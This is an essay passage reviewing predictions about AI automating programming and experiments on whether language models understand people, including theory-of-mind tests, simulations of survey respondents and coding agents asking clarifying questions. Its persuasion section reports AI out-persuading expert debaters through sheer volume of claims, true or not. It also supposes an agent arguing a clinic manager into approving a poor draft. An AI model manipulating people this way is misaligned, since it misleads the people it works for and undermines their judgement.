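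Later predictions are often bolder and vaguer. Welsh, who ran a company that used AI to deliver software, predicted that trained AI systems would replace most software except "very specialized applications", but the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Software Delivery Company Predicts 'The End of Programming'* gives no year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would soon write 90% of code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that people would still have plenty to do if he was right. Agents that take on more complex work face more decisions, and many of those depend on one organisation's habits or on something that only one person knows.

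The longest-range prediction comes from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who reportedly told the French radio station France Inter that programming would remain "a 100% human profession" even in 100 years. Windows Central reported the remark in *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans for most things* (2025), citing another outlet, El Cabildo. According to the article, Gates's reasons were that people are essential for finding errors and refining algorithms, and that AI can't replicate human creativity and judgement. Only the last reason could include knowing what users need.

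The claim that Gates expects a century of human programming fits badly with what he told CNN that summer. *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises' even him* (Coacci, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI couldn't yet do the most complex coding tasks, and that people in the field disagreed about whether this was a year or two away or "more like ten years away". He would be unlikely to describe the debate that way if he expected humans to keep programming for a century. The direct quotation deserves more weight. Gates may have told France Inter that programmers would stay necessary, and later accounts may have exaggerated what he said.

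### The surveys of AI researchers

Asking thousands of researchers the same question avoids some of the problems with individual remarks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it found email addresses for about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) reports the results.

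The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Each respondent saw four tasks and gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

At least five of the tasks involve software:

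- building a payment processing website from scratch
- fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further
- finding and patching a security flaw
- replicating a machine learning paper
- writing simple Python code from a specification and examples

The combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build the payment site by 2028. A payment site is among the most standardised things a programmer can build, because the business has already decided it needs one and customers everywhere expect roughly the same steps. The Python task is at level 1, since the person asking supplies both a specification and examples. Replicating a paper and patching a flaw also come with a fairly clear idea of success.

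The combined forecast also cannot show that AI has already reached a milestone, because the curves begin at the date of the survey. Language models could write simple Python functions before October 2023, but the forecast still had to put the 50% date for that task after the survey.

The broadest questions cover finding out what people need, but only implicitly. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include interviewing a clinic's staff and deciding what to build for them. The 2023 result, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, therefore implies at least a 50% chance that AI can do the interviewing and the deciding by then. This might not hold for interviewing, because the definition leaves out tasks where being human is an advantage in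 itself, such as serving on a jury, and someone could argue that patients open up more to a person.

The researchers' answers were inconsistent, however. A different group of respondents estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. The two events look nearly the same, yet the dates are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. My best guess is that naming a job reminds people of its less obvious parts, such as calming an angry client, but nobody has tested this.

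The wording of a question also changes the answers. A random half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. When a sceptic quotes "decades" from such a survey, that figure could be a result of the question's format.

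The forecast dates have also changed between survey rounds. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The forecast in that round was 2042, and the date for all occupations was 2098. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

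These surveys reflect only the views of people who chose to answer, which was 10% of those contacted in the latest round. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

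A smaller survey from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, reports that about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is small, and this definition of AGI is much less demanding than high-level machine intelligence, which must beat people at everything. But 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and the timing of a breakthrough is hard to predict.

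### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Its most relevant question for software uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below a set level. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected a model to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

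The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, one doubling about every seven months, the figure would pass eight hours around September 2027. For it to reach eight hours in 2030 instead, progress would have to slow to one doubling every 29 months or more from the start of 2027. Forecasters can have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a fourfold slowdown starting in 2027 is a strong prediction.

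The panel also forecasts AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The question asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after it does. On a similarly worded question, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the report first presented this as the probability of that scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

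On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By July 2026 it was October 2032. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

### How the predictions stand

The table gives each event as the forecaster defined it.

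| Date | Forecaster | Event | Year given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Billings and colleagues | Machines write most of their own code | By 2040 | Open, though Anthropic reports this for its own code |
| About 2019–20 | Jermaine, in Communications of the ACM | Software engineers say what a program should do and no longer write code | Decades away | Some developers already work this way |
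| About 2019–20 | Gottschlich, in Communications of the ACM | A computer builds an entire piece of software from a stated intention | Could take decades | Agents do this for many small programs |
| January 2023 | Welsh, in Slashdot | Trained AI systems replace most software | None | Nobody can score it |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | A top lab could get AI to code a payment processing site from scratch in under a year | At least 50% by 2028 | Open, with no agreed test |
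| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Open; 2042 in the next survey |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Open; 2098 in the next survey |
| March 2025 | Amodei, in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* | AI writes 90% of code | Near future | Anthropic put its own share at over 80% in May 2026 |
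| 2025 | Gates, in Windows Central | Programming stays a "100% human profession" | For 100 years | Already false if taken literally |
| August 2025 | Gates, in Coacci | AI does the most complex coding tasks | One or two years, or about ten, depending on whom one asks | Open; the short estimate runs out in August 2027 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) | Open |
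| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Open |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Open |
| Undated | Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away | Open |
| October 2026 | Cybernews survey, in Playtech | AI matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks | 22% say now, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five | Researchers disagree |

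Few of these forecasts have reached their target dates, so the record of errors is small, but it includes forecasts that were too early and others that were too late. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* traces the idea that machines will end human programming back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1965. Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was far too early. The researchers who said around 2019 that automated programming was decades away were too pessimistic, at least about small programs.

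The errors in the surveys aren't consistent either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers in 2019 expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 survey gave a date of 2059. But when Grace and colleagues compared their later rounds with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved further away. It would therefore be hard to correct today's forecasts by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

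### "Write an operating system"

Brockschmidt thought the words "write an operating system" could not lead a machine to something like Windows 10, "no matter how far we get in research".

The four-word phrase has 25 characters, including spaces. A string of that length, made from 26 letters and a space, can carry at most about 119 bits, enough to settle 119 independent yes-or-no choices. An operating system involves many thousands of choices, so the rest of the information has to come from somewhere else, whoever builds it.

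One source is what the builder already knows about operating systems. A language model has read a great deal about them and could fill the gaps with conventional choices, much as it does for a login page. The result would be a reasonable operating system, though not the one Brockschmidt had in mind. This answers part of his objection, because software can be useful without matching what the customer pictured.

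In the unattended builds that Marron describes, which are the most impressive cases, later systems have avoided the problem by starting from an existing application or a full specification. For example, an agent that can compare its work with a copy of Windows 10 doesn't need to guess what anybody assumed.

Brockschmidt's example also sets a standard that people can't meet, since a team of excellent engineers told only to "write an operating system" wouldn't produce Windows 10 either. They would ask questions and show drafts, and the objection gives no reason to think an AI will need decades to learn to do the same.

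People still raise this objection. In *AI for software engineering*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer calls the difficulty of specifying goals one of two "overwhelming obstacles" to programming by prompt, the other being hallucination. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that a participant in a workshop on teaching programming made much the same point as Dijkstra about the ambiguity of English. Another participant had just spent a week having one model write code, a second review it and the first apply the fixes, while no human read any of it. This came close to Jermaine's forecast, but she had still decided what the models should work on.

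### What a missed coding forecast shows

Most of the predictions are about software for which people supply much of the direction. Writing Python from a specification is level 1. The payment site, Jermaine's engineers and Gottschlich's stated intention are level 2, or level 1 if the description is precise enough. Amodei's 90% is a share of lines of code, regardless of who decided what the code was for. Levels 3 and 4 are covered only by very broad predictions, such as AI doing every task or every occupation.

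If AI writes nearly all code by 2028, people who expected this in 2040 will have been wrong, but the timing premise could still be true. An agent might write flawless reminder apps for every clinic that asks and never find out that patients can't get through to cancel. The failed forecasts still weaken the premise indirectly. Researchers who worked on automated programming put it decades away for reasons that sounded solid, and within a few years several of those reasons no longer held. A forecast that AI is decades away from understanding people now needs better grounds than an expert's impression that the problem looks hard.

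To test the premise, forecasters would have to predict a specific outcome. For example, they could estimate the year in which an AI agent will first do at least as well as a team of human consultants at reducing a clinic's missed appointments in a randomised trial. The agent would have access to the clinic's records, staff and patients, and would be told only to reduce missed appointments. None of the surveys above included a question like this.

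The closest thing to expert support for the timing premise comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert expects AI to handle day-long software tasks by 2030 but AGI only in 2050. The panel's definition of AGI excludes jobs that are mainly physical, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the 20-year gap. The experts must think that something else in office work is much harder than programming. That could be understanding people, but it could equally be reliability over months of work, or the gap could reflect the time it takes for a panel to agree that AGI has arrived.

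## Experiments on whether models understand people

If AI needs decades to understand people, current models should do badly on tests of that ability that don't involve software. Psychologists designed such tests for children or laboratory volunteers, and since about 2023 researchers have run many of them on language models.

### Beliefs that differ from the facts

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? An adult answers "the basket", because Sally didn't see the move. Young children tend to answer "the box", because that is where the marble is. Psychologists call this a *false-belief test*. It measures *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want.

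Software designers also need to keep track of what other people believe. When a clinic moves an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, its database has the new date, but the patient still thinks the appointment is on Tuesday until somebody tells her. The test only requires predicting what Sally will do, but the same ability is relevant to interpreting requests, because people leave out whatever they assume the listener already knows.

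The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tests to 11 language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tests, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

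Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to an early version of this work by changing the stories slightly. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the label. He argued that researchers should start out sceptical, and that failures like this one should count for more than a good average score.

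Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the wording of such stories step by step to find out why models failed. The models often didn't infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is inside. A model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so some of the errors may have come from gaps in knowledge about transparent containers rather than from trouble reasoning about beliefs.

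*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on a wider range of tests. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* summarises the results. People and models alike got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony but struggled to notice a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on the faux pas stories, but apparently because it tended to assume that the speaker was unaware.

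GPT-4 also did at least as well as people at understanding indirect requests, where a speaker only hints at what she wants. This tests whether a model can infer what a request means, but the examples are only a sentence or two long, and most listeners would catch the hint.

### Newer models and harder stories

By 2025 the simple stories were easy for the best models. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave models a story in which an object is in a red container but a character believes it is in a blue one, and asked for the probability that she would look in each. GPT-5 put about 100% on blue in every version of the story. The older GPT-4o put 43% on blue in one version and about 77% in others, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini put only 12–35% on blue.

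Models may succeed on the false-belief test because they have read about it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) quotes reasoning in which models identify the problem as a classic false-belief test. Its author doubts that familiarity explains their success, because reasoning before answering also helped on other kinds of theory-of-mind problems. Claude, Anthropic's model, still failed some problems whether or not it reasoned first.

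Researchers have responded with longer stories that contain more people and more events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on three collections of such stories. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, next to human scores from earlier papers.

| Test | Stories | People | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a program tracking events |
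|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | One person doing things around the house | 82.5% | 69.4% | 90.9% |
| MuMa-ToM | Several people acting and talking | 93.5% | 58.6% | 88.6% |
| FanToM | Conversations in which people have heard different things | 87.5% | 40.5% | 79.3% |

The last column shows that the difficulty lay in keeping track of events. Yi and colleagues had the model translate each story into a list of starting facts and a list of events, using seven types of action such as "open", "grab" and "tell". An ordinary program then simulated the events and recorded who was where and who had seen or heard what. The model answered the question from this record, so it no longer had to track, for example, whether Mary was in the kitchen when John mentioned the key forty events earlier.

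With the record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than people on the first test and came within nine points of them on the other two. Much of the apparent weakness in inferring what people think was therefore a weakness in keeping records. A coding agent can write a program to keep records, but Yi and colleagues supplied the rules for doing so themselves. When GPT-4o had to invent the rules, its scores fell by 10 to 13 points.

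Some questions in MMToM-QA are about what a person believes. Others are about what she wants, judging from the cupboards she opens and the things she leaves alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone got 93.3% of the belief questions right but only 51.5% of the goal questions. With the record, it got 89.0% of the goal questions right. The difference between the two kinds of question matters more for software than the averages do, because answering the goal questions is a small version of discovering an unvoiced need. A designer does something similar when she notices that patients ring the clinic three times and hang up.

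Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes and found that in 27 the record was correct but the reasoning was wrong. In one story, Karen opens the microwave, sees some chips and doesn't take them, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

It is still unclear how well the newest models do. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a test of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 from late 2025, that found persistent weak spots. It also cites a position paper that calls the existing theory-of-mind tests "broken" for language models, so low scores may be as hard to interpret as high ones. Still, models went from the level of a six-year-old to near-perfect scores on the basic test within about two years, which doesn't fit well with a wait of decades.

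### Predicting choices in the laboratory

Other researchers set beliefs aside and test whether a model can predict what people will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the best-known attempt, a model called Centaur. The team built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on records of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines with unknown payouts to play.

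Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. For each choice these people made, the model saw the description of the experiment and everything the person had done so far, and gave a probability *p* to the option the person chose. The score is the average of −log *p*, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them on some experiments outside its training data, including a spaceship game that other researchers had rewritten to be about magic carpets.

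This is understanding in the sense of prediction, and critics have raised several doubts about how far it goes. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than producing a whole series of choices. For example, if one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds and then their payout rates swap, a model that always expects the player to repeat her last choice will be right most of the time. If the same model plays by itself, it will stick forever with whichever machine it chose first.

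Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself. It reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Their comparison data came from a standard model of learning, not from human players. They also ran a game in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored like people when it played this game alone, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when more rounds were left.

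Another group, at Zhejiang University in China, removed the instructions from four of the experiments or replaced them with an order to always choose option "J". A model that relied on the instructions should then have predicted human choices badly. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that Centaur did worse than before but still beat the specialised models in all four. It must have got much of its accuracy from patterns in the earlier choices, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate.

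*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, that predicted the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments as well as a reproduction of Centaur did. Larger models were still better at predicting behaviour in experiments unlike those in the training data.

A clinic would need that second kind of prediction, and also the ability to simulate people from scratch, because it wants to know what patients would do with an app that doesn't exist yet and has no earlier choices to work from. Centaur's headline scores are therefore weaker evidence here than they first appear.

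### Simulating a thousand particular people

Predicting an individual's opinions is closer to what a software designer does. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 adults chosen to resemble the US population. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on society, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then took a long opinion survey and a personality test, and played economic games for real money.

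For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the answers to other survey questions, or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

People don't answer surveys consistently, so 100% accuracy is not a reasonable target. Park and colleagues had the participants retake everything two weeks later, and on the opinion survey they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The simulations reached these accuracies on the same questions:

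- 59.3% by always giving the most common answer in the sample
- 60.4% from age, sex, race and similar facts about the person
- 69.4% from the interview
- 72.8% from the interview and the other survey answers together

The figure usually quoted from this research, 85%, comes from an earlier version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it is a share of people's own consistency, not a raw rate of agreement. On that scale, the newest result is about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), while always giving the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency the simulation closes, which is about two thirds.

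Two thirds is still a lot to learn about someone from a conversation and a questionnaire. The model scored 67.1% with only a random fifth of each transcript, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well. Some of the answers were more or less in the transcript, but the model had to infer others. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can work out that she probably has no supervisor at work. Programmers also make sense of short requests by filling in what someone didn't say from what she did.

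The simulations did much worse on the economic games, where people decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help, and no simulation predicted these choices better than guessing the average. The simulated people also behaved more rationally than the real ones. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money is at stake. This is a problem for software, because a patient can sincerely tell an interviewer that check-ups matter to her and still miss the next one.

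Park and colleagues also took their survey questions from existing questionnaires. The model had to predict how a given person would answer, but it didn't have to work out which questions were worth asking. If a clinic's survey never mentions the phone line, even a perfect simulation of every patient won't reveal that patients can't get through to cancel appointments.

### Simulated customers

Companies could use such simulations as *synthetic users*, which are customers simulated by a model to react to a product before real customers see it. Park and colleagues list product development among possible applications. They didn't test reactions to products, but their results suggest what would go wrong if a company simply told a model to play "a 70-year-old woman from Ohio".

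Simulations that had only demographic facts agreed with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the real person 61% of the time. A company that asked 50 of them about its reminder app would mostly get the same opinion from each. Simulations given the interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, but their answers still varied less than real people's. In five psychology experiments, simulations with the full information exaggerated the effects of the treatments, typically by a factor of about five. They got the relative sizes of the effects roughly right, so they might help a company choose which of several designs to try first, but not predict how much any of them would achieve.

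Averages over large groups are easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specially trained model with Claude Opus 5.5, which was given only a few examples. On new survey questions, about 3.3% of the people in a group would have had to change their answer for Claude's prediction to match the real result, compared with 4.7% for the specially trained model. On opinion questions from surveys that the special model had trained on, Claude got the direction of the differences between groups right 80.9% of the time, a modest improvement on the 76.8% achieved by an ordinary statistical model based on demographics.

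For the clinic, a simulation that is accurate on average could even mislead. It would probably show, correctly, that most patients are satisfied with reminders, but a designer also needs to hear about the minority who share a phone with their family.

### Persuasion

If models can talk people into things better than experts can, they might seem to understand people very well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions further than every group of humans:

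- by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers
- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament
- by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance, and could win up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

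In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. This may be because a longer list of arguments is more likely to include the one that moves a particular listener. If so, the AI doesn't have to know beforehand which argument that is.

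The limited AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which suggests it is at least not bad at reading a conversation. But the study doesn't measure any of the three abilities directly. It comes closest to measuring prediction, since a persuader benefits from anticipating how people will respond. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which opinion to promote and which general strategy to use. Finding out what someone needs is almost the opposite task, because the other person's situation should determine the conclusion.

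Persuasion can even get in the way of useful software. Trial and error works only if customers judge drafts accurately, and an agent that is good at arguing could talk a clinic manager into approving a poor one. Participants in the study were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A manager persuaded to approve an app might well change her mind within months.

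### Whether success on these tests is understanding

Kosinski thinks that theory of mind emerged in language models as they learned to predict text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study that fits this view, in which Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what the characters in a story would know. But Trott and colleagues also found that statistical patterns in language couldn't fully account for how people answered, so people may be using something that text alone doesn't supply.

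Critics argue that a correct answer reveals little about how a model reached it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system with real cognition and one without it can look identical if researchers compare only their outputs. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from a person's.

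*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would probably work on any data with some regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted human choices in economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's choices only 35% of the time. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people. It doesn't answer the objection, because a model trained on the artificial player's choices might have learned those just as well.

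Most of this dispute doesn't matter for building software. Namazova and colleagues, who are among Centaur's critics, make the point with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold doesn't model how proteins physically fold, but biologists still find it extremely useful. Similarly, it doesn't matter to a clinic whether its software agent has a mind, as long as the agent detects that patients can't cancel appointments.

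The dispute does matter when the two sides expect different results in unusual cases. A model that has only learned what usually happens in stories about labelled bags will fail when the bag is transparent, and its average score won't reveal this weakness. People's needs are also easiest to miss in unusual cases. Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh averages is too strict for a shift planner, whose users will notice a mistake and complain, but it is about right for a pill reminder, because one patient in a thousand might skip a dose for a reason that hardly anybody has written about.

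## Experiments on whether models work out what a user wants from software

Some experiments tell a coding agent only part of what a user wants, then check whether its program does what the user wanted. This is a closer test than stories about marbles. The requests are at level 2, and the experimenter has the full requirements written down, which real clients seldom do.

### From literal answers to plausible guesses

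In 2017, a common complaint about automatic programming was that computers interpreted people's requests too literally. *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* (Davey, 2017) is an interview with the researcher Long Ouyang about program synthesis, the automatic writing of code from examples or descriptions. A system that interprets requests literally might answer "a" when asked for a word starting with "a".

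Ouyang showed people the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and asked what rule the experimenter had in mind. People tend to answer "an odd number of As" because they consider why the experimenter chose those examples and left out AA and AAAA. A literal system might settle on "any number of As", which fits the examples equally well.

Simple probability shows why this helps. Suppose the strings have at most six letters, and the experimenter randomly picks three different strings that fit the rule. If the rule is "any number of As", there are 20 possible sets of three, so the chance of seeing A, AAA and AAAAA is 1 in 20. If the rule is "an odd number", that is the only possible set. Someone who began with no preference between the rules should now favour "odd" by 20 to 1, whereas a literal system still rates them equally. Ouyang wanted a synthesiser that reasons about examples the way people do.

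Language models have mostly got past this literalism, probably because they learned from text that uses words in the ordinary way. But the usual meaning of a request may not be the one the user has in mind. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted only the numbers that occur once needed 1, 3, 4. The code runs without errors and looks right, so this user may not notice the mistake for some time. Guessing the usual meaning works for most people, but an agent that noticed the second reading could have asked which one the user wanted.

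### How the experiments work

According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), most real sessions with coding agents open with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction, whereas benchmark tasks usually describe the problem in full. Researchers therefore make the benchmarks vaguer, usually like this:

1. They take a task that has a full description and tests that decide whether a program solves it.
2. They remove details from the description.
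3. They give the full description to a second language model, which plays the user and answers the agent's questions from it.
4. They run the agent with the full description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus the chance to ask questions.

The drop in performance from the full to the shortened description measures the effect of the missing details, and the third run measures how much of the lost performance the agent can recover by asking questions.

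In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 500 reports of problems in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary and also played the user. When asked something the full report didn't answer, the simulated user had to reply that it didn't have that information.

In one task, the summary describes a method that fails when it receives "bytes" (raw data, which Python 3 keeps separate from text), although a similar method accepts both bytes and text. The summary doesn't name the method, so an agent that can't ask questions has to search the project for two methods that differ in this way. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method failed and for an example of a failing input. The simulated user named the method, Header.fromstring, and had no example, but said the input should contain the full header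 data as bytes. This identified both the method to repair and the input it had to accept. The repair counts as working if it passes the project's tests, which is easier than satisfying the project's maintainers.

Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8% of the tasks when it could ask questions about missing details. That was 74% more than it solved without asking (which works out to roughly 15%) and about 80% of what it solved with full reports (roughly 34%). Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% with questions, also about 80% of its full-report rate. Two open models, DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 59% and 54% of their full-report rates when they could ask.

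The information that helped was fairly mundane. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks when it asked which files needed changing, and 38% when it didn't. Asking a good question here depends more on knowing how people fix bugs than on understanding what users need.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

The agents in that experiment asked questions because their instructions required it. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any, even when the summary left out nearly everything useful.

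In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a summary and recorded whether they asked any questions. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries. When told emphatically that its success depended on having all the details, it asked nothing about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model, never asked under any of the instructions. With encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked needlessly about more than 90% of the full reports.

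Sonnet 4's improvement suggests that it could often tell something was missing but carried on by default. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that models need specific training to handle missing information, and that current training may put too much weight on finishing the task. If so, models fail to ask partly out of habit, which is probably easier to correct than a lack of understanding.

Models that carry on sometimes guess right because convention supplies the missing details, as it does with a login page. One summary concerned how a program interprets two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder recalled internet standards and C conventions, concluded that the existing cutoff was wrong, and wrote a correct fix without looking through much of the code.

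The models that did ask questions differed in how well they asked them. Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether there was a known workaround, and often learned nothing. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, so Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

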